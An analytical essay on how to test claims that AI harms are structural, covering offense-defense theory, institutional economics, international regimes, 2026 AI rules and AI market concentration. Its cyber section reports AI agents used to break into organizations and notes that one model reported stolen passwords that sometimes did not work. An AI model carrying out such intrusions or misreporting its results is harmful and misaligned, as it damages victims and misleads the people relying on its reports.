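*The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, a 1997 draft by Fearon, finds "decidedly mixed" historical support for offense-defense theory. The major powers have kept the peace since nuclear weapons made conquest impossible among them, which supports the theory. States that share a border also fight far more often than states that don't, though that could also be because neighbors have more to quarrel about.

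### When states choose how much to arm

Most of this literature is about how likely an attack is to succeed with given forces. Fearon's 2018 article "Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy", which Zwetsloot assigned in his syllabus, treats the size of the forces as a choice. An attacker with forces *A* defeats a defender with forces *D* with probability *mA*/(*mA* + *D*), where *m* is the offensive advantage. The attacker has an even chance of winning when its forces are 1/*m* times the defender's. If *m* = 0.5, it needs twice the defender's forces for an even chance, and with equal forces it wins one time in three.

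Fearon found that a larger offensive advantage leads states to arm more, and can thereby make conquest *less* likely. A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose two states each have an income of 1 a year and consume whatever they don't spend on arms. A state that conquered the other would have 1.5 a year to consume from then on, which is both incomes less the damage from the war, and would no longer need an army. If it lost, it would have nothing. Before attacking, it can put one whole year's income into arms, and it is patient enough not to mind. If each state normally spends *a* on arms, attacking doesn't pay as long as

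1 − *a* ≥ 1.5 × *m*/(*m* + *a*).

At *m* = 0.1, each state has to spend about 6% of its income to deter the other, and an all-out attack would succeed about 63% of the time. At *m* = 0.25, each has to spend 25%, and the attack would succeed only half the time. The technology favors the attacker more at *m* = 0.25, but the defender's larger army more than offsets this. Both states are worse off because they pay for much larger armies.

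Europe's railways before 1914 fit this pattern. They let a state move a huge army to its neighbor's border in days, which on its own makes a sudden attack easier. Governments responded by conscripting and training more men. Germany enlarged its army in 1912 and 1913, and France lengthened military service from two years to three. When war came, the armies in the west were large enough to hold an unbroken line from Switzerland to the sea, and neither side could break through for most of four years. But the railways also helped the defenders directly, by bringing up reserves faster than an attacker could advance on foot, so this case doesn't prove that army size was decisive.

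More arming can't always make up for the attacker's advantage. In the simplified model, once *m* is above about 0.27, no level of arms deters an attack and the two states fight. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a later paper that Dafoe co-wrote, finds that states are best off when defense has a large advantage, because deterrence then requires little military spending. They are worst off when offense has an intermediate advantage, because they pay for large armies and any wars are large. When offense has a very high advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less costly. A small shift toward offense could therefore be worse than a large one.

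### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe found another reason not to treat the balance as a constant, which is that it can change when both sides spend more. If it takes $3 million to defeat $1 million of defenses, defeating $2 million often takes more or less than $6 million. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it, but a wall along the whole border may be very hard to get past. In 1940 the German army went around the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that didn't cover the border with Belgium. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have been able to extend the line, and Germany's extra spending might not have made up for that.

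They apply the same reasoning to zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has ten flaws, each side finds one flaw per unit of effort, and the two search independently. If both put in five units, the attacker finds five flaws and the defender finds, on average, half of those, so the attacker has 2.5 zero-days. If both put in ten units, each finds every flaw and the attacker has none.

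| Effort by each side | Flaws left to the attacker | If the defender fixes only half of what it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a defender with enough troops can cover every point at which the attacker might break through. The last column, which isn't part of their model, shows that the reversal depends on the defender fixing what it finds. If half the flaws stay open, more effort keeps helping the attacker.

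The pattern also doesn't hold for every kind of attack. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 80% of the time, two missiles get through out of ten, and twenty out of a hundred. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fill the air with enough interceptors to reverse this, though they think defensive drones might be able to against a drone swarm. The question matters for AI because software is easy to copy, so AI can greatly increase the effort on both sides without changing anything else about the conflict.

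### Where estimates usually go wrong

Three errors are common in claims that AI favors attack or defense.

Assuming one balance for all domains is a mistake, because an estimate that averaged cases favoring offense with cases favoring defense would be wrong about both. Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, defined for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. In Ukraine, small drones have made it very dangerous to advance with tanks, which helps whichever side is holding ground. In June 2025, Ukraine hid similar drones in trucks and used them to hit bombers at air bases deep inside Russia, where they helped the attacker.

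AI that makes attacks cheaper favors attackers only if it doesn't make defense cheaper by the same proportion. Suppose an intrusion into a company's network costs the attacker $100,000 and the defense also costs $100,000, so the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's is 1. If AI halves the attacker's cost and the defense stays the same, the ratio falls to 0.5. If AI also halves the cost of an equally good defense, the ratio is still 1. A test showing that a model can break into computers provides evidence only about the attacker's cost.

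*Taking force levels as fixed.* In the simplified version of Fearon's model, suppose *m* rises from 0.1 to 0.25 and an analyst assumes that defenders keep spending 6% of their income. She would predict that an all-out attack now succeeds about 81% of the time, but once defenders respond, it succeeds half the time. Her prediction would still be right for the period before they respond, which may be when the danger is greatest.

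### AI in cyber operations

There is plenty of recent evidence that AI helps attackers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organizations. By Anthropic's estimate AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The group broke into only a few of its targets, and the passwords the model reported obtaining sometimes didn't work. In April 2026 the company tested how well two of its models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In July 2026 AI agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face.

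AI has helped defenders too. In August 2025 DARPA, the US defense research agency, held the final of a competition for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. In July 2025 Google said that its Big Sleep agent had found a flaw in the SQLite database that attackers knew about and were about to exploit. In April 2026 Mozilla said that a single release of Firefox fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

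The Firefox evidence appears on both sides because the same model can find flaws for Mozilla and for an attacker. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, AI has increased the effort available to both, and the result depends on how close the defender gets to finding every flaw. Mozilla's security team argued that flaws are finite and that defenders could soon find them all. That is plausible for Firefox because Mozilla is well staffed and most copies update themselves, although each release can add flaws.

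Many other systems look like the last column of the table. According to Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, organizations fully fixed only about 54% of the known flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as VPN gateways, and took a median of 32 days to fix them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. This evidence suggests that AI helps the defenders of well-maintained software and helps attackers against much of the rest, at least until organizations repair their systems faster.

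None of this evidence measures the balance as Glaser and Kaufmann define it. DARPA published cost figures for its defensive systems, but these were for planted flaws, and there is no comparable figure for attackers. Most of the other evidence comes from companies describing their own products, and firms that repair their systems in time don't make the news. A useful estimate would fix a target and its defenses and compare how much an attacker must spend to get in with and without AI, then repeat the comparison for a defender who also has AI.

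Jervis's other variable, whether offense can be distinguished from defense, is easier to judge, and the answer is discouraging. The same tool can find flaws whether its owner means to repair them or exploit them. States also break into each other's networks to learn what attacks are coming, and the victim can't easily tell such spying from preparation for an attack. So states can alarm each other even if AI turns out to favor defense. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's warning about states rushing into each other's networks depends on this ambiguity as well as on how easy it is to attack.

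The security dilemma doesn't apply to ordinary crime, because a bank that improves its defenses doesn't frighten thieves into stealing more. Cheaper attacks may still increase theft by making it more profitable, but this effect doesn't depend on anarchy, and better policing could address it.

### Second-strike forces

The usual labels "offensive" and "defensive" are misleading in nuclear strategy. A second-strike force is the part of a country's nuclear arsenal that could survive a surprise attack and hit back, typically missiles on submarines or mobile trucks. Jervis treated a secure second-strike force as equivalent to a strong defense, because it deters an attack without threatening the other side's ability to deter one. Missile defenses sound defensive but can favor whoever strikes first, because a system too weak to stop a full attack might stop the few missiles left after a first strike.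 Van Evera similarly argues that defending populations against nuclear attack would create far greater dangers than it removed.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried that AI could find hidden launchers, for example by searching satellite images. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average ten survive, and the chance that all are destroyed is practically zero. If AI raises the attacker's chance to 98%, two survive on average, and there is about a 13% chance that all are destroyed. This assumes that each launcher's fate is independent, but in practice a jammed satellite or a good decoy could save dozens at once, and breaking the defender's codes could expose them all.

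So even a very capable search system may leave an attacker facing the loss of a city or two. No country has publicly shown that it can find all of a major rival's missile submarines at once, and AI can also help hide launchers by planning their movements or designing decoys. Using AI to locate *most* of a country's missiles may therefore not be enough to prevent retaliation. The conclusion would change if the attacker also had missile defenses that could reliably stop two missiles.

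The other side would also respond. With 200 launchers instead of 100, the chance that none survives falls from about 13% to about 2%. The Pentagon estimated that China's arsenal grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads in 2024. Analysts have offered several explanations, including fear for the survival of its missiles. Building more launchers is expensive but fairly safe. A country that couldn't afford them might instead plan to launch as soon as its radars indicated an attack, which would protect its missiles but leave it only a few minutes to check whether the warning was true.

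Glaser and Kaufmann would class much of this danger as *first-strike advantage*, the gain a state gets from moving before its rival, which they separate from the cost of attack and defense. Two countries could both be impossible to conquer and still each have a reason to fire first in a crisis, if each believed that its missiles wouldn't survive an attack by the other. Making the missiles harder to find would remove that reason, but making territory cheaper to defend wouldn't.

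## Checking for rules, norms and missing institutions

Two countries can have the same AI technology and similar companies, and one can still suffer more harm because its rules are worse. Writers who blame a harm on "governance gaps" or "weak institutions" usually mean something like this. In *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990), North distinguished institutions, which are the rules of the game, from organizations, which are the players. In everyday English, "institution" covers both. A writer who calls for "new institutions" for AI often has a new agency in mind, which North would call an organization. A new agency changes institutions in North's sense only if it brings rules that others follow.

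In North's account, institutions consist of formal rules, informal norms and enforcement, which change at different speeds. A legislature can replace a statute overnight, but it can't change people's habits by decree, and a new enforcer needs time to hire staff and win cases. North thought this explained why Latin American countries that modeled their constitutions on the U.S. Constitution got very different results from the United States.

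### A harm that nobody can cheaply sue over

North built his theory on transaction costs, an idea he took from the economist Ronald Coase. These are the costs of making and enforcing an agreement, including the cost of measuring what each side has delivered. If these costs were zero, people at risk from someone's conduct could pay that person to be careful whenever it was worth the money.

Suppose a developer with no competitors publishes a model that imitates voices. Thieves use it to trick 20,000 people out of $1,500 each, or $30 million in total, and safeguards costing $5 million would have prevented this. If a million people were equally at risk, each had an expected loss of $30 and would have gained by paying $5 toward the safeguards. But finding a million people, explaining the risk and collecting the money could easily cost more than $25 per person, which would wipe out the gain. Each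 person would also do better to let the others pay.

Suing afterwards is no easier. A victim would have to show which model the thieves used, and that the developer was at fault for what strangers did with it. If a lawsuit costs $10,000 and succeeds one time in five, nobody will sue over a $1,500 loss. The developer therefore saves $5 million by skipping the safeguards and pays nothing to the victims. If a rule made it pay for even a fifth of the losses, perhaps through one lawsuit on behalf of all the victims, it would owe $6 million, so it would install the safeguards.

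In the Uber crash, by contrast, the law already had a workable rule for the harm. There was one victim and one car, and everybody knew who owned it, so Elaine Herzberg's family reached a settlement with the company within two weeks.

North also argued that early rules narrow later choices, because organizations grow up around them and then defend them, which he called path dependence. Suppose legislators wait three years before making the voice developer liable, and by then 10,000 small firms have built products on its free model. If each has to spend $5,000 to adapt, the rule costs $50 million more than it would have at the start, and the firms are much better organized than the victims. Similarly, a 1996 American law shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and many companies that grew up under it have defended it since.

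### Who makes the rules

Elinor Ostrom, who studied how villagers and fishermen manage shared resources, distinguished three levels of rules in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Operational rules govern daily conduct, such as who may fish where. Collective-choice rules determine who may set or change the operational rules, and constitutional rules determine who gets that power. For AI, a duty to test a model before release is an operational rule, a grant of authority to an agency to design the tests is a collective-choice rule, and the division of power between the federal government and the states is a constitutional rule. A writer who refers to a missing rule could mean a gap at any of these levels, and filling a gap at one level may not fill a gap at another.

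### Rules between states

No legislature can supply a missing rule between countries, but Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that self-interested states still create international regimes, which are sets of principles, norms, rules and procedures that governments expect one another to follow on a subject such as trade. Regimes lower transaction costs. For example, thirty governments that wanted to share reports of AI accidents would need 435 agreements if they negotiated in pairs, but only one if they used a common forum. Regimes also help governments see who is complying, which strengthens the effect of repeated play. Keohane thought a regime could outlast the dominance of the state that set it up, because maintaining a regime is easier than creating a new one.

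John Mearsheimer replied in "The False Promise of International Institutions" (1994) that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power, and that strong states write rules that suit them and drop rules that no longer do. Keohane and Lisa Martin asked why, if so, governments put so much effort into institutions.

Trade law offers evidence both that institutions can constrain powerful states and that powerful states can disable them. In 2003 the United States withdrew its steel tariffs after World Trade Organization judges ruled against them and the European Union prepared to retaliate. The United States later blocked the appointment of new judges, and the organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. An analyst who blames an AI harm on a missing treaty should therefore ask whether the strongest states would have complied with one. If not, the distribution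 of power is probably a better explanation.

### Norms as the structure itself

Alexander Wendt went further than Keohane in his 1992 article "Anarchy Is What States Make of It", arguing that self-help doesn't follow from Waltz's ordering principle. States learn to see each other as enemies, rivals or friends from how they treat each other, and these shared understandings are a large part of the structure. As an example, Wendt later observed that 500 British nuclear weapons worry the United States less than five North Korean ones.

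Keohane argues that rules change a state's incentives, and Wendt adds that norms also shape what it wants. An AI race would be structural in Wendt's sense if the United States and China raced because each had come to see the other's progress as a threat. To check this, an analyst can imagine the same capabilities but a different relationship between the states. For example, the United States would presumably be less alarmed if Britain, rather than China, had trained the world's most capable model.

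Verification can help players in a stag hunt, who already prefer mutual restraint, but it won't help two states that regard each other as enemies if each wants to win.

Realists object that a government can't know how long a friendship will last and would be foolish to rely on it. France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945 and now share a currency, which supports Wendt. A realist would answer that American troops kept the peace while the two countries became friends.

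### Institutions as cause and as remedy

Writers on AI often move from "a rule would have prevented this" to "the lack of a rule caused this". The first claim is true of almost every harm. A ban on computers would have prevented all harm from AI, but nobody thinks the lack of such a ban caused it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat regulation mainly as a way to counteract pressure from elsewhere, such as Uber's market and its engineers' careers. Calling for regulation is sensible in such a case, but that doesn't make the lack of regulation the cause.

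To show that an institution caused a harm, an analyst needs to compare places or periods that differ in the rule and in little else. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company refused to apply for a permit. Uber sent the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them and the rules were looser, and the fatal crash happened there fifteen months later. So the rules affected where Uber tested, but they explain the crash itself much less well, since a permit would not obviously have kept the emergency brake on.

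Besides missing liability, as in the voice example, two kinds of institutional cause come up often in writing on AI.

Open release is one such norm. The researchers in Clarke and Whittlestone's example gain reputation from publishing language models only because their field expects good science to be open. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. Many researchers criticized the decision, and OpenAI published the full model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. The criticism shows that the norm existed but not that it did harm, and open release also lets outsiders find faults. The leading American developers have since stopped publishing their best models, though protecting their revenue explains that at least as well as a new norm does.

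Rules can also fail because enforcement is weak. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated, non-AI system to demand repayment of welfare debts from more than 400,000 people. The calculation was unlawful, and tribunal members repeatedly ruled so. But the tribunal didn't publish those rulings and the government didn't appeal them, so other recipients never heard about them. Another law against false debts would have made little difference without better enforcement.

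### Institutional logics in alignment work

Some scholars of organizations use "institution" more broadly than North does. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) applies their approach to alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act on intended values. An institutional logic is a shared pattern of beliefs and practices by which people judge what is rational and appropriate. The theory describes seven, those of the family, community, religion, state, market, profession and corporation. A company follows a market logic if it hires the cheapest workers to rate a model's answers, and something closer to a professional logic if it hires teachers to rate lessons.

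Sarkar and Faik propose that an analyst first identify which logics guide a developer's decisions. She then checks whether a secondary logic also shapes those decisions, a combination they call "hybrid", or whether the organization only borrows its language, in which case the logic is "hijacked". Next she examines how the system disturbs the field that adopts it and how the organization responds to outside pressure. Finally, she maps each logic to typical structural risks and harms. For example, a market logic carries a risk of market failure, which can show up as insecure jobs, and a state logic carries a risk of surveillance, which can show up as lost privacy.

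Sarkar and Faik's only worked case is a hypothetical university that buys a tutoring system the vendor has trained on past exchanges between students and graduate tutors. The university publicly presents the system as a complement to human tutors, but its internal plans include savings on their labor. Sarkar and Faik conclude that professional and market logics form a true hybrid, partly because the contract is long. They expect the faculty on the oversight committee to protect teaching standards, but see nothing that protects the tutors' jobs or their claims over the data.

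The "hybrid" verdict is doubtful. A long contract shows that the commercial arrangement will last, but not that professional standards will, and the gap between the public statements and the internal plans looks more like hijacking. The mapping also assigns risks to each logic in advance, so an analyst who finds a market logic will always list market risks. She can rule any of them out only in the last part of the procedure, when she checks how the system is actually used.

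Sarkar and Faik's "structure" is also closer to Wendt's than to North's. For North, the university is a player, and buying the system is its choice. The case would fail the single-actor test too, because the university could remove most of the harm by cancelling the contract.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to bring in an outside auditor and to put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it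 sets no common auditor or testing method. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as a single page and notes that Trump called the approach "self-policing".

The accord is not a formal rule in North's sense. The signatories seem to have known this, since the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

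The accord could still become a norm. On December 3 officials met the companies and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. The companies say only that they "will aim" for board committees to review compliance by that date.

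Sarkar and Faik's signs of a true hybrid are that the secondary logic lasts, that it shapes ordinary decisions, and that the organization has a credible way to settle conflicts between logics. The accord is too new to judge on the first two, since as of early December it consisted of a stated intention and a timetable. On the third, a board committee could overrule executives who wanted to release a model against an auditor's advice, but the committee's members also answer to the company's shareholders. Good evidence of a norm would be a signatory that delayed a product because its auditor objected, or that lost customers because it missed a deadline.

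Existing law might give the accord some force. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, has penalized companies for breaking their own privacy promises and could try the same with a safety promise, though nobody has yet tested this on the accord.

### The Illinois audit law

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls it the first American state law on AI to require independent audits. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a threshold of computing power. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill as the Senate passed it, lists their main duties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted text, lists the penalties.

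| | White House accord | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard | Each company, with shared best practices to follow | Each company, in a framework it must publish |
| Outside check | An auditor, with no common method | A yearly audit from 2028, by a firm with no financial stake in the developer |
| Penalty for a breach | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
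| Who can enforce it | Nobody | The state's attorney general |

The law changes the rules by making it illegal for a developer to ignore its own framework or mislead the public about it. It also forbids retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers. But it sets no minimum level of safety, and a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer in the bank case could therefore lower its standard, release the model with a summary of its risk assessments, and justify the change a few weeks later.

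The fines are also small. A company at the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the largest fine for a first violation, so the law barely changes its payoffs. The law's other effects could be larger. Customers and insurers can read the published audit summaries, and people who are harmed keep their other legal remedies, although they can't sue under the act itself.

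The industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). This is North's problem of measurement. Auditing costs little when the standard is precise, but a company that writes its own standard has reason to keep it vague.

At the signing, Pritzker warned against letting a few companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", but the law largely leaves out ordinary costs. It covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The $30 million voice fraud falls far below that threshold. The law addresses disasters that courts and governments would have noticed anyway, but omits losses spread thinly across many people, which are the harms most convincingly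 explained by a missing rule.

Its enforcement will also take years to develop. Developers must file disclosure statements from January 2027, but audits and the duty to publish a framework start in 2028, and the state's first report on incidents is due in 2029.

The Illinois law may not survive in its current form, because the federal government and the states disagree about who may regulate AI developers, a dispute at Ostrom's constitutional level. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), no federal statute overrode state AI laws as of late November. A House bill would bar new obligations on developers in three areas, including third-party auditing, but one of its sponsors now wants stricter state laws to stand. The Illinois law lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal rule, provided that rule also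 requires independent audits.

### Harms that are structural only in this sense

Economists can describe a missing rule as a payoff. In the voice example, they would correctly say that skipping the safeguards is worth $5 million to the developer. But the developer had no rival to race, and it would have made the same choice with ten. AI didn't make rushing more rewarding than being careful, and the fraud spread slowly enough for someone to step in. If everyone involved is in one country, only the check for rules explains why the harm continued.

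In other cases the problem is a gap in the rules, and no one is rewarded for the harm it causes. Suppose a town uses an AI system to decide who qualifies for housing support. The law lets applicants appeal against "a decision by an official", and a court rules that the system isn't an official. A family that the system wrongly rejects then can't appeal. The town gains nothing from the mistake, and its staff would gladly correct it, but the law gives them no power to reopen the case. Liability wouldn't help much, since no one was careless, and neither would a treaty or a new competitor. The legislature has to amend the law so that applicants can also appeal against the system's decisions.

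## Checking for market concentration

Sometimes a new competitor is the obvious remedy for a harm. If only one company sells AI software for reading chest X-rays, hospitals have to accept its price, errors and terms, and a second seller would give them an alternative. Economists who blame such a harm on structure mean market structure, which is how many firms there are, how large each one is, and how hard it is for another to enter.

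### Structure, conduct and performance

In the late 1930s the Harvard economist Edward Mason proposed classifying industries by observable features and checking whether industries of the same type behaved alike. His former student Joe Bain turned this into a research program. In their structure-conduct-performance approach, the structure of a market shapes its firms' conduct, such as their pricing and research spending, and that conduct determines how well the market performs for customers. In 1951 Bain compared 42 American manufacturing industries. Profits averaged about 12% of shareholders' equity in industries where the eight largest firms made more than 70% of sales, and under 8% in the others.

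High profits should attract newcomers who charge less, so Bain had to explain why the profits lasted. He attributed this to barriers to entry, meaning whatever lets established firms keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. He named three: economies of scale, cost advantages from sources such as patents, and customers' attachment to familiar products.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, found strong barriers to entry in the market for large AI models that developers adapt to many uses. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $100 million or more, while answering one more question cost very little, so the average cost fell with every new customer. Established developers also had data, engineers and chips that newcomers struggled to get, and had begun to keep their models' designs secret. They concluded that the most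 capable models tended toward natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several firms that each pay to train an equivalent model.

### Why a few large firms may be harmless

Harold Demsetz argued in 1973 that Bain might have reversed cause and effect. Suppose one of ten equal firms finds a much cheaper way to make its product and wins half the market. The industry is now concentrated and its largest firm very profitable, but customers are better off. Demsetz reasoned that if concentration kept prices high, small firms would profit too, because they could charge those prices. In his data, only the largest firms were more profitable in concentrated industries. An AI developer may likewise have 60% of a market because its model makes the fewest errors, in which case breaking it up could leave customers with worse models.

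William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued in 1982 that even a monopolist may have to keep prices low if others could easily replace it. In a perfectly "contestable" market, a newcomer can enter when prices rise, take the profit and leave before the monopolist reacts. Airlines were the favorite example, because a plane can move to another route. But later studies found that fares depended on how many airlines actually flew a route, so the threat of entry restrained fares less than the theory suggested. It probably restrains AI developers even less, because a developer that leaves the market can rent out its chips but can't recover the money it spent training a model that is already out of date.

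In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), John Sutton explained why some markets stay concentrated as they grow. Suppose an industry earns $10 billion a year after running costs, and each firm must spend $2 billion a year on research to stay in it. The industry can support five firms. If its earnings grow tenfold and the required research spending stays the same, it can support fifty. But if firms compete by outspending each other on research, the required spending may also rise tenfold, and the industry can still support only five.

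Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier AI systems has roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If developers' combined income also tripled each year, the market could support the same number of developers. If it only doubled, that number would shrink by a third every year.

### The concentration index

Regulators usually summarize market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. Four firms with shares of 50, 25, 15 and 10 percent give 2,500 + 625 + 225 + 100 = 3,450. Four equal firms give 2,500, ten equal firms give 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same index, so the uneven market of four is about as concentrated as one with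 2.9 equal firms.

The Department of Justice's *Applying the Merger Guidelines*, part of the guidelines that the American antitrust agencies issued in 2023, calls a market highly concentrated if the index is above 1,800. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100, to a level above 1,800. A merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*. If two of six equal firms merge, the index rises from 1,667 to 2,222, so the agencies would presume the merger illegal. They wouldn't have under the 2010 guidelines, which set the thresholds at 2,500 and 200.

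Lawyers call this the "structural presumption", and the Mercatus Center's *Decoding the 2023 FTC and DOJ Merger Guidelines* describes the change as a return to a "structural approach". In both phrases, "structural" has Bain's meaning. The companies can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that new competitors would soon enter the market, so the law leaves some room for Baumol's objection.

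The index is only as reliable as the definition of the market. It also doesn't show whether the same firm stays on top, or who owns whom. Korinek and Vipra report that at the end of 2023 OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. Counted separately, these firms contribute 2,470 to the index. But Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models and was its main investor. If the two count as one firm with 69%, the contribution rises to 4,810.

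### Waltz's oligopoly

Waltz took much of his idea of structure from this branch of economics. He argued that firms seeking their own profit create a market without intending to, and that states seeking to survive create the international system in the same way. Economists classify markets by the number of large firms, and he classified international systems by the number of great powers. He defended his preference for two great powers partly by citing studies of oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers. With fewer parties, agreements are easier to reach and keep, and each party has more to lose if they collapse.

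The international sense of "structure" was borrowed from the economic idea of market structure, and both are mainly about how many large actors there are. Waltz himself noted that firms, unlike states, compete under a government. A claim that "a handful of actors control AI" is therefore ambiguous until the writer says whether the actors are firms or states, which matters because competition policy can deal only with firms.

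### Chips, cloud, models and applications

The AI industry has several layers, and they differ a great deal in how concentrated they are.

| Layer | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Data center GPUs, early 2024 | Nvidia 98% | At least 9,600 |
| Cloud services, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | 1,340 to 1,440 |
| Companies' spending on language models, 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | About 2,800 |
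| Visits to chatbot websites, January 2026 | ChatGPT 65%, Gemini 21% | About 4,700 |

Chips are the most concentrated layer. The 98% figure, which Korinek and Vipra take from a Wells Fargo report, covers only graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells. Google designs a different type, the TPU, and Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly because of its TPUs. Google has also begun to sell TPUs to outsiders. According to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026), Google's parent company has agreed to supply them through Oracle and another firm. Counting every type of AI chip would therefore lower Nvidia's share, but a single firm's share above about 42% is enough to put the index above 1,800.

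The cloud market, in which companies rent computing power, is below the threshold. The table's shares come from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, as reported in ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). The range allows for unlisted small providers. A year earlier, the three leaders had 29%, 20% and 13%, according to Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Their contribution to the index has since fallen from 1,410 to 1,293, because Amazon lost share and Google gained it.

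New firms are also entering the cloud market. CoreWeave, which specializes in AI, grew from almost nothing to the top ten in about two years, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, first joined the list in the third quarter of 2026. But these figures cover all cloud services, and only about a third of that spending is on AI, so the market for AI computing alone could be more concentrated.

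Ownership of the chips themselves, by contrast, has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If the five companies held equal parts of that 71%, they would add about 1,000 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, but two companies with 30% each would add 1,800. Epoch AI bases its estimates on incomplete disclosures and warns on its methodology page that they are significantly uncertain.

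The best recent figures for models come from Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic and so has a reason to present it favorably. Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of companies' spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. The three firms contributed about 2,700 to the index in 2023 and about 2,800 in 2025, so their contribution hardly changed even though Anthropic replaced OpenAI as the leader.

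Concentration is harder to judge among applications. By Similarweb's estimates, ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites fell from about 87% to about 65% in the year to January 2026, which would take the index from around 7,600 to 4,700. But website visits leave out the many people who use phone apps or get AI answers in a search engine. User counts don't measure market share either, because one person can use several chatbots. Google said in October 2026 that its Gemini app had reached a billion users, but that figure doesn't show how many people had left ChatGPT. Outside chatbots, thousands of firms sell AI tools for law, accounting, medicine and other fields, many of them built on the same few models.

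### How long a lead lasts

When Vipra and Korinek wrote in 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of its competitors, and a natural monopoly looked plausible. Their revised paper of November 2024 reported that 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users compare answers from two unnamed models. It described the market as fiercely competitive, with prices that barely covered the cost of running the models. The price of a given amount of OpenAI's output had fallen by 92% in less than 20 months.

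The lead on that leaderboard has changed hands often. Anthropic briefly took first place in March 2024 and Google in August. In 2025 xAI led in February, Google in March, OpenAI in August and Google again in November. The leaderboard is an imperfect measure of capability because users vote for a pleasant style as well as ability. But a monopolist protected by high barriers would not normally lose its lead so often.

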